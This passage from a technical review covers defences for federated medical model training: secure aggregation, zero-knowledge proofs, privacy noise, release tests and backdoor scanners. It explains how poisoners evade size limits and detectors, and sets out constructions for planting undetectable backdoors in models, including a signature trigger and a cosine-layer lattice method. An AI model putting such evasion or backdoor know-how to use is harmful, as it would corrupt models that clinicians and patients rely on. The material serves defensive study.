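The constant $\beta$ controls how strong the effect is. In the two-hospital example, the pooled gap is 0.245 and the local gaps are 0.10 at A and −0.10 at B. With $\beta = 5$ and equal patient numbers, A's weight would rise from 50% to 73% and B's would fall to 27%. B treats most of group Y and has the worse results, so FairFed could widen a pooled gap that comes from differences between hospitals.

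FairFed's developers tested it only on yes-or-no predictions and had not yet studied what happens when hospitals use different methods to reduce bias locally. It is also vulnerable to manipulation, because a hospital can keep its full weight by reporting a local gap equal to the pooled one. *Fairis* notes that, according to Kasyap and colleagues, FairFed does not contain their attack, and proposes an alternative rule that provably limits each participant's influence and guarantees that no participant's weight falls to zero.

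Reducing a gap usually lowers accuracy somewhat. In one experiment in *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025), correction reduced the average local gap from 0.287 to 0.019 and the pooled gap from 0.215 to 0.015. Accuracy fell from 84.8% to 81.3%, or 35 more wrong predictions per 1,000 people. With strong privacy noise, accuracy was about the same, but the correction left a larger local gap of 0.076 and a larger pooled gap of 0.072. Whether the lower accuracy is acceptable in medicine depends on which errors increase, because a gap can also close when the model misses more cases in the better-served group, which improves nobody's care.

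A hospital can sometimes fix the problem without retraining. Hospital B could lower the risk threshold at which the model flags a case, which would catch more cases in both groups but cause more false alarms. If the model misses cases because of B's scanner, replacing or recalibrating the scanner would be better.

### False counts

All these measurements depend on hospitals reporting accurate counts. If B reported 85 detected cases in group Y instead of 60, the pooled sensitivity for group Y would rise to 85% and the gap would fall from 25 points to 2. B might report the wrong number to avoid an investigation or because of a programming error.

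Ali and colleagues require each hospital to prove that a count lies between zero and the number of patients, without revealing the count itself. This stops a hospital from reporting a million detections, but B can still report 85 because 85 out of 100 is possible.

In *ZKP-FedEval*, Commey, Appiah and colleagues (2025) aim instead to prove that the model's error is acceptably low. The coordinator publishes the shared model, a maximum acceptable error, and a number that changes every round so that nobody can reuse an old proof. Each participant calculates the model's average error on its own data. A participant whose result is below the limit sends a zero-knowledge proof, which confirms this without revealing the error. The coordinator counts the valid proofs.

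The team tested the system on handwritten digits and smartphone motion data, with 5 to 20 simulated participants. For the digits, a participant took 0.4 to 0.5 seconds to evaluate the model and produce a proof, and the coordinator took about 0.3 seconds to check it. Each proof was under a kilobyte.

These figures are for a much weaker proof than the design calls for. Commey and colleagues acknowledge that their program checks only whether the error is below the limit, not whether the participant calculated it correctly by running the model. A hospital whose true error was 2.0 could enter 0.1 and produce a valid proof. Proving the whole calculation would take much longer, especially for a large image model.

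Even with a complete proof, the hospital would still choose the data, and it could test the model on its easiest patients or on records with wrong labels. The proof would also not reveal differences in error between patient groups. If the error is 0.2 for 900 patients in group X and 1.5 for 100 patients in group Y, the average is 0.33, which is below a limit of 0.5. Detecting such a gap would require each hospital to prove its counts for every group, using a list of test patients it committed to before receiving the model.

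Someone allowed to read the records can check the counts more simply. Suppose B has to keep a list of the 85 patients in group Y whose disease it claims the model detected, and 25 of those detections are false. Without taking any records out of the hospital, an inspector could pick ten patients from the list at random, run the model on their scans, and compare the results with their records. The inspector would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one false detection.

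## Checking updates that the coordinator cannot read

Most of the checks described so far require the coordinator to read each hospital's update. Hospitals may refuse, because an update can reveal something about the patients whose data produced it. If they encrypt their updates, the coordinator can no longer run most detectors or robust aggregation rules. Cryptographers have found ways to restore some of these checks, but they usually require more computation or communication, or extra assumptions about whom the hospitals can trust.

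### What an update can reveal

A hospital computes its update from its patients' records, so the update contains information about them. In gradient inversion, someone who sees an update tries to reconstruct the images or text that produced it. In membership inference, someone who already has a person's record tries to find out whether a hospital trained on it. Membership alone can disclose a diagnosis. Everyone in the *FedMann* training data had multiple myeloma, for example, so showing that a person was in the data would reveal that they had the disease.

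Early gradient inversion attacks recovered single training examples. According to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), later attacks extended to large batches, leaks that build up over several rounds, and text from language models. *Shadow defense against gradient inversion attack in federated learning* (2025) treats the reconstruction of patients' images as a real threat and tests a defence on several types of medical image.

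In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) judged these attacks unlikely to succeed against modern image classifiers and object detectors, even when a participant trains on one image at a time. They studied a coordinator that follows the protocol but tries to reconstruct images from the updates it receives. All three detectors they tested resisted reconstruction in ordinary training, but one, the small model YOLOv8-nano, became vulnerable when participants trained it in inference mode, a setting meant for using a finished model.

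This is fairly reassuring for hospitals that train large imaging models. It is less informative about models of text or patient records, or about a coordinator that deliberately alters the model it sends out. The YOLOv8-nano result also shows that the risk can depend on a software setting that few hospitals would think to check.

The risk from membership inference is less clear. *PRoVEFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) lists it as a threat, along with attacks that infer whether a disease is present in a hospital's data, but doesn't measure either. Encrypting the updates can't fully prevent these attacks, because an attacker can also test the finished model, which every hospital receives.

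### How secure aggregation hides an update

Secure aggregation shows the coordinator the sum of the updates but no individual update. In the simplest version, each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one hospital adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose hospitals A, B and C have updates of 3, 5 and −2 for one parameter. A and B agree on 7, A and C on 4, and B and C on 6.

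| Hospital | Update | Masks | Coordinator receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +7, +4 | 14 |
| B | 5 | −7, −6 | −8 |
| C | −2 | −4, +6 | 0 |
| Sum | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The masks cancel in the sum, so the coordinator gets the right total. In practice, the hospitals let the numbers wrap around, like the hours on a clock. If they wrap at 1,000, B's −8 becomes 992. The hospitals choose their masks from the whole range, so a masked value is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 999, whatever the update was.

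A corrupted update is just as well hidden. If a faulty script at C sends 400 instead of −2, the coordinator receives 402, which looks no stranger than B's 992. The sum is now 408, so the coordinator might suspect a fault, but it couldn't tell which hospital caused it. If C reverses the sign of its update and sends 2, the coordinator receives 4 and the sum is 10, which probably wouldn't attract attention.

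The coordinator can't measure the size of a masked update, compare its direction with the others, or check it against the hospital's earlier updates. It also can't sort the values to find a median. The geometric median still works, because it needs only sums.

Secure aggregation doesn't hide everything, either. If the sum is 6 with hospital C and about 8 in the next round without it, C's update was probably close to −2. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which a coordinator inferred participants' data from sums over changing groups. It also cites an attack in which the coordinator gets around the encryption by sending participants different models. As a remedy, the paper suggests that each participant report a short fingerprint of the model it received, so that the others can exclude anyone whose fingerprint doesn't match the majority's.

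### Proving that an update is small

A hospital can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its update is below a size limit without revealing the update. RoFL (2021) added such proofs to secure aggregation, but the coordinator had to abandon the round if it caught someone cheating. ACORN (2023) made the proofs smaller. One version can also remove cheaters and continue, but with 1,000 participants it needs 9 to 13 message exchanges in every training round, whereas Armadillo needs three.

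In Armadillo, each hospital encrypts its update $x_k$ with a new secret key $s_k$:

$$y_k = A s_k + e_k + c\,x_k$$

Here $A$ is a public table of random numbers, $e_k$ is a random error, and $c$ is a scaling factor large enough for the coordinator to round the errors away later. The coordinator adds up the encrypted updates:

$$\sum_k y_k = A \sum_k s_k + \sum_k e_k + c \sum_k x_k$$

If the coordinator learns the sum of the keys, it can subtract the first term, round off the second, and read the sum of the updates. A key has only 256 numbers, however large the model is. Each hospital splits its key into shares and sends them to a committee of participants. The committee members add up the shares they receive and return only the totals, so the coordinator never learns an individual key.

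Each hospital also publishes a commitment, which fixes its update without revealing it. To prove that the update is no larger than a limit $B$, the hospital finds four whole numbers that make up the difference:

$$B^2 = \lVert x_k \rVert^2 + a_1^2 + a_2^2 + a_3^2 + a_4^2$$

A hospital can show that its update is within the size limit by proving that the squared limit minus the update's squared size is a sum of four squares. This is always possible for an update within the limit, because every non-negative whole number is the sum of four squares. Suppose the update is (2, 4, −1) and the limit is 6. The squared size is 21, and the difference is 36 − 21 = 15, which is 9 + 4 + 1 + 1. If the update were (20, 4, −1), its squared size would be 417 and the difference would be −381, which can't be a sum of squares. The proof system's numbers also wrap around, so the hospital must prove that its numbers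 are too small to wrap. Otherwise it could disguise a huge update as a small one.

A similar proof limits each parameter separately. The hospital also proves that it encrypted the update it committed to and split the key correctly. If any proof is invalid, the coordinator leaves out that hospital's update and continues with the rest.

On one thread of an Apple M4 processor, a participant needed about 1.1 seconds and sent 166 kilobytes for a model with roughly 1,000 parameters, and needed 15 seconds and sent 660 kilobytes for one with roughly 16,000. The proofs took up nearly all the time. In a simulation with 1,000 participants, the whole process took 37 to 55 seconds, compared with at least 203 to 341 seconds for ACORN. Most of that time was spent waiting for slow devices. ACORN's developers had never implemented the version in this comparison, so Ma and colleagues estimated its computing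 time from the operations it needs.

*FedMann*'s 29 parameters would be easy to handle, but most imaging models are much larger than any model in these tests. If time and data kept growing in proportion to model size, a hospital would need about 25 minutes per round and send at least 53 megabytes for the digit-reading network with 1,663,370 parameters. A hospital could probably manage that, though the encryption settings would need adjusting.

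The committee is a bigger obstacle, because the tests used 512 members, more than a federation of ten hospitals can supply. Ma and colleagues also describe a simpler version in which each participant sends every other participant a share of each number in its key. They reject it as too demanding for large federations, but in a federation of ten, each hospital would have to send only about 2,300 shares.

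The hospitals must still trust the coordinator to follow the protocol. A malicious coordinator could forward an honest hospital's message with the wrong commitment, and a committee member's complaint about the mismatch would then reveal part of that hospital's key.

### What a size limit cannot show

Ma and colleagues recommend size limits as a practical first defence but acknowledge that more sophisticated attacks can evade them. They cite a study of backdoors in which a limit at the 90th percentile of honest updates almost stopped attacks that rely on enlarged updates. One in ten honest updates exceeds such a limit, and the hospital sending it would have to scale it down first. A children's hospital might have to do this in every round.

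An attacker can still send an update as large as the limit allows. In the example with five hospitals, the honest updates were 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, and the bad one was −10. A limit of 1.5 would rule out −10 but allow −1.5, which pulls the average down from 1.075 to 0.56. The coordinator would have no reason to reject −1.5, and the attacker could repeat it in every round.

A small update can also be harmful because of its direction, and reversing every sign in an update doesn't change its size. In the chest-drain example, hospital C's update has a size of 0.41, so C could prove that it was below a limit of 0.5. The proof would be equally valid if C had mislabelled its films, treated unusual patients or set out to sabotage the model.

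The proof also doesn't show where the numbers came from. A hospital could have trained on invented records, or skipped the training and sent small random numbers. Proving every step of the training would take far more computation, and it still wouldn't show that the records described real patients.

Weighting by patient numbers creates another loophole. To get a weighted average from a sum, each hospital multiplies its update by its patient count before encrypting it. If the counts are secret, the limit must be loose enough for the largest hospital. If the limit is set for hospital A's 600 patients, hospital C, with only 100, could send an update six times larger than it should. The coordinator can prevent this by requiring hospitals to publish their patient counts and giving each hospital its own limit, although a hospital could still lie about its count.

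### Running a robust rule on encrypted updates

PRoVeFL can run rules such as Krum on encrypted updates. It divides the coordinator's work between two or more organisations. Each holds part of the decryption key, and they can decrypt a number only if all of them cooperate. The design is supposed to keep updates private as long as at least one of these organisations is honest.

In each round, the coordinators jointly create a random number $r$ that none of them knows. Each hospital multiplies its update by $r$ while $r$ is still encrypted. For Krum, the coordinators calculate the squared distance between every two encrypted updates and decrypt only the results, which are $r^2$ times the true distances and therefore in the same order. In the five-hospital example, the Krum scores were 0.13, 0.05, 0.10, 0.25 and 237.64. If $r$ were 30, the coordinators would see 117, 45, 90, 225 and 213,876,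 and Krum would still pick the second hospital.

To compute the trimmed mean, the coordinators sort the encrypted values, using masked differences to tell which of two values is larger. They can also run FLTrust, which compares each update with a reference. Each coordinator checks the others' calculations against the hospitals' published commitments, and an honest coordinator refuses to decrypt if the two don't match.

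Kasyap and colleagues compared PRoVeFL with RoFL and with ELSA, an older system with two coordinators. The comparison covers only size limits, because the older systems don't support the more complicated rules.

| Parameters | RoFL | ELSA | PRoVeFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62,000 | 278 s, 0.8 GB | 1.9 s, 0.9 GB | 0.7 s, 0.001 GB |
| 273,000 | 2,229 s, 3.8 GB | 7.3 s, 7.3 GB | 0.9 s, 0.006 GB |
| 818,000 | 4,742 s, 11.4 GB | 18.1 s, 18.1 GB | 1.1 s, 0.016 GB |

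Two of the ELSA entries have identical figures for time and data, which may be a copying error. The complicated rules need more communication. With 100,000 parameters and ten participants, FLTrust needed 26 megabytes, the trimmed mean 61 and Krum 110. With 200 participants, Krum needed 26 gigabytes, because it compares every pair of updates. Hospital federations would rarely be large enough for this to matter.

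Checking the calculations could be much slower. The paper counts the operations but doesn't report how long they take. Under Krum, the coordinators have to check every parameter for every pair of hospitals, so the work grows with the number of hospitals, although the paper says it doesn't depend on the number of participants. Ten hospitals form 45 pairs, so a model with 100,000 parameters would need 4.5 million checks. If each check took a millisecond and two coordinators shared the work, checking would take more than half an hour per round.

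The privacy protection also has gaps. All the masked differences contain the same factor $r$, so a coordinator can divide one by another to cancel $r$ and learn the ratio of the unmasked differences. A hospital working with a dishonest coordinator could also calculate $r$ from its own update. Kasyap and colleagues add a small random amount to each result to prevent this. But the amount must be too small to change the order of the results, so the hospital and coordinator might still estimate $r$ quite well.

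PRoVeFL's commitments are a more serious problem. For each parameter $u$ of its update, a hospital publishes the commitment $g^u$, where $g$ is a public number. Recovering $u$ from $g^u$ is practically impossible only if $u$ could be any of an enormous number of values. If the hospital rounds each parameter to one of 65,536 values, anyone can calculate $g^u$ for all of them and look up the match. Armadillo avoids this by mixing a new random number into every commitment. PRoVeFL would need a similar change before hospitals could rely on it to hide their updates.

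Such a scheme also needs coordinators that won't collude. Ma and colleagues point out that this is hard to ensure when one company owns all the servers. Hospitals can ensure it more easily, because a university or a public agency could run one of the servers.

### Trusted hardware and small groups

Another option is to let the coordinator's computer read the updates while keeping them hidden from the coordinator's staff. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a sealed area whose memory the rest of the machine can't read. Before sending anything, each hospital checks a certificate from the chip confirming that the agreed program is running in this area. It then encrypts its update so that only this program can decrypt it.

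The program can run any detector or robust rule on the decrypted updates, without the heavy arithmetic that encrypted calculations need. It then releases only the combined update and any alarms. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) mentions one such scheme, SEAR.

The hospitals have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the program. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such sealed areas, for instance by measuring how long operations take or how much power the chip uses. A dishonest coordinator would be well placed to try this because the machine is in its building.

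Hospitals that don't want special hardware or proofs can use secure aggregation in small groups. The coordinator sees only the sum of each group's updates and compares the sums, which adds almost no computation. If one sum looks strange, at least one hospital in that group is probably responsible, but a strange update is harder to notice within a sum than on its own.

To find out which hospital it is, the coordinator could change the groups from round to round, but this would undermine the privacy of the updates. Suppose A, B and C send 3, 5 and −2 in every round, and the coordinator learns that A and B add up to 8, A and C to 1, and B and C to 3. It can then work out A's update:

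$$\frac{8 + 1 - 3}{2} = 3$$

The coordinator can then work out the other two by subtraction. It has identified C as the odd one out, but it has also uncovered every update. Real updates change between rounds, which makes both the leak and the search less precise. Fixed groups would prevent this leak, but then the coordinator couldn't tell which member of a group was at fault.

### Proving that the coordinator followed the rules

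The hospitals also have to trust that the coordinator runs the detector it promised. A dishonest coordinator could unfairly exclude one hospital or accept a bad update from another it favors. Hospitals can test for this without cryptography, but with zero-knowledge proofs the coordinator can show that it ran the promised detector in every round.

*Kick Bad Guys Out!* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes CustodianFL, a detector with such proofs. In the first stage, the coordinator computes the cosine similarity of each hospital's model to the previous shared model and to the hospital's own previous model. If any similarity is below a threshold, the coordinator runs a second stage, in which it measures each model's distance from the previous shared model and excludes those whose distance is more than $\lambda$ standard deviations above the average.

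The coordinator then proves that it carried out both stages correctly. On a 16-core machine, generating the proof took 33 seconds for a small image network, 96 seconds for a text model and 100 seconds for a larger image network. Each proof was 128 bytes, and a participant could check it in 3 milliseconds.

The proofs are this fast because they cover only the second-to-last layer of each model. In the small image network, this layer has 7,936 of the 1,199,882 parameters, or 0.7%. An attacker who knew this could change only the other layers. For attackers who adapt to the detector, Han and colleagues propose a version that uses the full model to decide which hospitals to exclude. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a proof for the whole small network would take about 83 minutes.

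A proof can also be correct when the coordinator's decision is bad. Han and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 in most of their experiments. If ten honest hospitals' distances followed a bell curve, about three of them would exceed that threshold. One hospital with unusual patients could trigger the second stage, and the coordinator could then exclude several honest hospitals and still prove that it had followed the procedure. The design also keeps the thresholds secret, so unless the coordinator commits to them in advance, it could choose thresholds that exclude a particular hospital.

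Lesaignoux and colleagues use a public threshold and prove both the detection and the final averaging. Each hospital scales its update to a length of 1 and publishes a commitment to each parameter and another to the update's original size. The hospital sends the actual values to the coordinator, which adds up the scaled updates and measures how similar each one is to the total. The coordinator drops updates whose similarity is below the threshold and averages the rest at their original sizes.

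Square roots and divisions are expensive to prove, so the coordinator checks the similarity in a form that avoids them. Let $v_k$ be hospital $k$'s scaled update, $\bar v$ the total and $\tau$ the threshold. The coordinator keeps the update if

$$\bar v \cdot v_k \ge 0 \quad \text{and} \quad (\bar v \cdot v_k)^2 \ge \tau^2 \lVert \bar v \rVert^2$$

In the chest-drain example, the similarities are 0.85 for A, 0.96 for B and 0.59 for C. With a threshold of 0.7, the coordinator would drop C and could prove that it had applied the rule correctly, even if C's update differed only because its patients were unusual. With a threshold of 0.903, which Lesaignoux and colleagues used when they timed the proofs, it would also drop A.

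Anyone who checks the proof uses all the commitments that hospitals published for that round, so the coordinator can't omit or replace an update. The proof doesn't reveal which updates the coordinator filtered out, or how many, which makes it harder for attackers to learn how to get past the filter. But an honest hospital won't know that its update was filtered out unless the coordinator tells it.

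The method was about as accurate as the ones that inspired it. The team tested it under six attacks, with 20 or 30 participants, on handwriting, synthetic records and tweets. On average, its accuracy was 2.7 percentage points lower than with plain averaging and no attack. The loss was 1.8 points with FLAegis, the detector the method is based on, and 2.8 with the median, but neither of those comes with a proof. The new filter checks only the direction of an update, so an attacker could exaggerate the size of an update whose direction is plausible. A size limit would be a useful addition.

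At the scales tested, the proofs took minutes to generate and check, and needed hundreds of megabytes. Both figures grow with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of hospitals. Lesaignoux and colleagues argue that minutes or even hours of extra computation may be acceptable in medical imaging, where collecting and preparing the scans takes much longer.

In both systems, the coordinator reads the updates, and the proofs hide them only from other hospitals and outside auditors. Lesaignoux and colleagues left out encryption that would hide updates from the coordinator because combining all three protections would have been too much for one paper.

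### How privacy noise affects poisoning

Secure aggregation hides each update but not the shared model, which can still reveal who was in the training data. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise. A training method $M$ is differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one member and any set of results $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

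A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. The "member" can be one patient or a whole hospital. To protect whole hospitals, each hospital shrinks its update if the update exceeds a limit $C$, then adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every parameter.

The same guarantee limits poisoning. Suppose the shared model would have a 1% chance of failing on a certain type of patient if a particular hospital were honest. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$, that hospital could raise the chance to at most 2.7%, whatever data it used. A malicious hospital could ignore the size limit, so the coordinator would have to enforce it, for example with a zero-knowledge proof.

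This protection weakens quickly as $\varepsilon$ grows. At $\varepsilon = 10$, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 22,000, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing. The guarantee is also weak if it covers single patients, because the factor is then multiplied in once for each poisoned record. With 250 poisoned records and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the combined factor is $e^{25}$, about 72 billion.

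Nayak (2024), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Aggregation*, measured the effect of noise during an attack. The test divided 12,000 synthetic records with 24 features unevenly among 20 simulated institutions. Five institutions reversed and doubled their updates in each of 60 rounds. The F1 scores are for the rarer class, which made up about 30% of the records and represented cases such as fraud or high clinical risk.

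| Method | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no attack | 0.841 | 0.722 |
| Plain average | 0.677 | 0.030 |
| Average with noise | 0.663 | 0.024 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.767 | 0.393 |
| Trimmed mean with noise | 0.651 | 0.119 |

Noise and the size limit gave no protection by themselves. They also removed most of the benefit of the trimmed mean, because noise reorders the values that the rule sorts. Three of the four methods under attack were less accurate than always predicting the common class, which would have been right about 70% of the time.

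Nayak's formula for the privacy level is

$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{q}{\sigma}\sqrt{2T \ln(1/\delta)}$$

where $T$ is the number of rounds and $q$ is the chance that an institution takes part in a round. With $\sigma = 0.2$, $\delta = 0.00001$ and $q = 1/20$, this gives about 9.3. But every institution took part in every round, so $q$ should be 1 and $\varepsilon$ is about 186, which offers no meaningful privacy. An amount of noise that already did serious damage to the trimmed mean was therefore still far too small to protect anyone. Nayak presents the formula as a rough guide and recommends a more exact calculation for real use. The study has one author and no clinical data, so the figures may not carry over to hospitals.

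Noise can also hide a poisoned update from a detector. In Nayak's settings, the size limit was 3 and the noise on each parameter had a standard deviation of 0.6. In a model with 1,000 parameters, the noise in one update would have a size of about 19, more than six times the limit. If two hospitals had identical updates of the maximum size, the cosine similarity between the noisy versions would be about 0.02 instead of 1. Chance would typically shift that figure by 0.03 in either direction, so the coordinator couldn't tell an honest update from one that pointed the opposite way.

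How well the coordinator can check updates depends largely on who adds the noise. If the hospitals use secure aggregation, each can add less noise, because only the total needs enough to protect them. This makes the sum more accurate, but the coordinator can't inspect individual updates. If the hospitals trust the coordinator, it can instead collect the updates without noise, filter them, and add noise once to the result. The detector works normally, and the noise still protects patients from anyone who later tries to extract their data from the shared model, but the coordinator has read every update.

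## Testing the combined model, tracing a fault and removing its effect

Some bad updates will get past the coordinator's checks, and encryption may prevent it from checking individual updates at all. The coordinator can still test the shared model before hospitals use it on patients. If the model fails, the coordinator has to work out which hospital caused the failure and how to undo it.

### Release tests

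In the simplest release test, the coordinator runs the model on a held-out set of its own cases, which no hospital trains on, and releases it only if the error rate is below an agreed limit. But a held-out set is usually small and may resemble some hospitals' patients much more than others', so the hospitals need to test the model too. *Training, Evaluation, and Model Management*, a guide from Singapore's government technology agency, recommends reporting results overall, by participant and by subgroup, which would show any gaps between groups. It also recommends testing whether abnormal updates can distort the model.

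Suppose the old model detected 90% of cases at each of ten equally large hospitals, and the new one detects 90% at nine of them but 70% at the tenth. The average is 88%, which would pass a minimum of 85%. Applying the minimum to each hospital separately would catch the problem but also cause false alarms. If each hospital tests the model on 100 sick patients, a model that truly detects 90% of cases has a 4% chance of scoring below 85% at any one hospital, and about a one-in-three chance of doing so at one or more of the ten. Before blocking the release, the coordinator could ask a hospital that reports a failure to repeat the test on other patients.

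A hospital can also run the old and new versions on the same patients and look at the cases where the answer changed. The new version might correct 40 of the old version's mistakes but make 40 new ones. Accuracy would be unchanged, but if most of the new mistakes involve untreated collapsed lungs, a radiologist should find out why.

*BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) turns this comparison into a vote. In each round, the testers receive the new model and a series of previously accepted models. Each tester calculates how each class's error rate changed from one model to the next, and votes to reject the new model if the latest change is unusual compared with the earlier ones. If at least $q$ testers vote to reject, the coordinator discards the round and returns to the previous model. The vote works with secure aggregation because the testers need only the combined models.

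The coordinator has to choose $q$ so that dishonest or mistaken testers can neither block a good model nor save a bad one. With $n$ testers, $f$ of them dishonest, and a share $\rho$ of the honest ones judging correctly, this requires

$$f + (1-\rho)(n-f) < q \le \rho\,(n-f)$$

With ten hospitals, one of them dishonest, and $\rho = 0.8$, any $q$ from 3 to 7 works. With four hospitals, one dishonest and one honest but mistaken, $q$ would have to be both more than 2 and at most 2, so no value of $q$ makes the vote safe.

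Andreina and colleagues tested the vote on everyday photographs, with 100 simulated participants and ten testers per round. The attacker taught the model to label cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds. None of the testers had pictures of such cars, but they noticed the attack's side effects on other images. When they looked back over 20 earlier changes, they caught every attack and wrongly rejected 2% to 3% of clean rounds. The coordinator, testing alone on its own images, also caught every attack but rejected 11% to 19% of clean rounds.

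However, the attack was conspicuous because a single participant replaced the whole model in one round, after 10,000 clean rounds had made it very stable. Each setting had at most 15 attacks, and the results depended heavily on how far back the testers looked. When they looked at 30 earlier changes instead of 20, they missed 20% to 60% of the attacks. A clinical model that trains for 50 rounds may never become so stable, and poison that builds up slowly would not cause a sudden change.

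The other hospitals can also outvote the one that sees a real problem. If a new version performs worse only for babies, the children's hospital may be the only one to reject it. The coordinator should investigate a single rejection even when the model passes the vote.

### Why averages miss rare harm

A backdoor that affects 1 patient in 1,000 can lower accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. If a model is right about 90% of the time, a test on 10,000 patients measures its accuracy to within about 0.6 points, so a drop of 0.1 would be too small to detect. A test on 1,000 patients has a 37% chance of including no affected patients. The coordinator would need about 3,000 patients for a 95% chance of including even one, and a single missed diagnosis would look like an ordinary mistake.

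Testing the model separately on each hospital's patients makes a backdoor easier to detect if the affected patients are concentrated in one place. If a backdoor affects 0.1% of the federation's patients, and they all attend a hospital with a twentieth of the total, it affects 2% of the patients there. Hospitals can also break down their errors by features that might act as triggers, such as scanner manufacturer or type of pacemaker. Neither method helps against an artificial trigger, because no ordinary patient's scan contains the attacker's mark.

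### Searching the model for a backdoor

A backdoor scanner can search for a trigger without needing a patient image that contains it. In one method, trigger inversion, a program searches for a small change that makes the model give the same wrong answer on many images. A clean model should require a large change, so if a small patch is enough, the model probably has a backdoor.

The search can be slow because the program may have to try every pair of classes. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme, describes scanners that took an average of 50 hours to check one object-detection model, when the limit was ten minutes. A newer scanner, ODSCAN, first uses a few clean images to pick out the pairs of classes most likely to be involved, and takes a few hundred seconds. But a scanner of this kind misses the backdoor if it can't reconstruct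 the trigger's form.

A scanner's success on one type of attack is weak evidence that it will detect another. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) tested ODSCAN on attacks that affect a whole scene instead of one object. ODSCAN's accuracy was 50% in every test, no better than chance, while the paper's own scanner, DistScan, averaged 96%.

Other scanners examine the model's parameters. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares the changes that training made to a small language model with the changes in clean models. The method flagged every backdoored model in the paper. It also flagged two of the six clean models, but none after the researchers adjusted for the overall size of the changes. With only six clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39%. A federation would also need clean models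 for comparison, and it can't be sure it has any.

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) comes closest of these to clinical use, applying a method that looks for poisoned records to chest X-rays shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels. The method examines how the finished model responds to every training image, so the coordinator, which doesn't have the images, can't run it. Each hospital could run it on its own images, but a malicious hospital could falsely report that it found nothing. None of these experiments scanned a medical model trained by a federation, so they give no detection rate for one.

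### A limit on what any scanner can find

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that no backdoor scanner can work against every possible attacker, except in very small problems. A scanner therefore has to assume something about the attack, though it may work well when the assumption is right.

An earlier paper, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), showed a stronger result. Whoever trains a model can hide a backdoor in it that no efficient program can find. One method works on any model but hides the backdoor only from people who can't inspect the model's code. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. If an input contains a valid signature, the model gives whatever answer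 the attacker wants. Without the key, no efficient program can find an input on which the altered model and the original differ.

The other method hides the backdoor even from someone who can read every parameter and all the training data. It applies to simple networks with one hidden layer, such as

$$\text{answer} = \text{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the input. The trainer draws the numbers $g_i$ and $b_i$ at random and leaves them fixed, and training sets only the weights $w_i$. A malicious trainer chooses a secret change $s$ and draws each $g_i$ so that $g_i \cdot s$ is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding $s$ to any input then moves every cosine half a turn, which reverses its sign and so the answer. Telling these $g_i$ from those of an honest trainer would require solving a lattice problem that the proof assumes is too hard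 for any efficient program.

In a federation, mainly the coordinator or whoever supplies the starting model could carry out this attack. A hospital receives the random numbers after someone else has drawn them, so it can't tamper with them. The hospitals can protect themselves by generating the numbers jointly, as Goldwasser and colleagues suggest for trainers in general. The proof also doesn't cover ordinary data poisoning. Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoned records would probably leave detectable traces, though the detectors they have in mind need the training data.

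Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the result to deep networks whose first layer is random and fixed. Unlike the earlier backdoor, theirs makes very different inputs produce almost the same output. They also point out a weakness in the cosine method: someone without the key can alter inputs at least as effectively as the attacker.

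Even if nobody can detect a backdoor, it may be possible to remove it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that adds numbers, wrapping around at a limit such as 100, but gets 15% of sums wrong. To find 5 + 8 without asking for that sum, a user can pick a random number, such as 20, and ask for 5 + 20, which is 25, and 8 − 20, which wraps around to 88. The user then asks for 25 + 88, which wraps around to 13. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so the user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common result. An attacker would therefore gain nothing by corrupting the program's answer to 5 + 8.

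The method works only if the right answers follow a simple enough pattern, such as a nearly linear formula. A basic risk score might meet this condition, but there is little reason to expect that reading an X-ray does.

### Disagreement between models

Another way to look for poisoning is to run several models on the same patients and watch for changes in how often they disagree. Abtahi and colleagues propose using MEDLEY, a framework that shows clinicians the differing answers of several models instead of one combined answer. A hospital would first measure how often the models normally disagree, then look for sudden increases, especially in one group of patients. In federated learning, staff at each institution would watch which local models disagree most with the others.

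Checking particular groups is essential because the overall number of disagreements can hide a backdoor. If the models normally disagree on 400 of 10,000 scans (4%), chance typically shifts that number by about 20. A backdoor that affects 1 patient in 1,000 would add at most 10. If those 10 were all among 200 scans from one group, disagreements there would rise from about 8 to 18, which is much easier to notice.

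The models also have to be trained on different data. If hospital C's poisoned records helped train all of them, they may all make the same mistake. A federation could train a separate model without each hospital in turn, but a federation of ten hospitals would need ten extra training runs. Comparing the current model with earlier versions takes less computation, but any improvement will also make their predictions differ.

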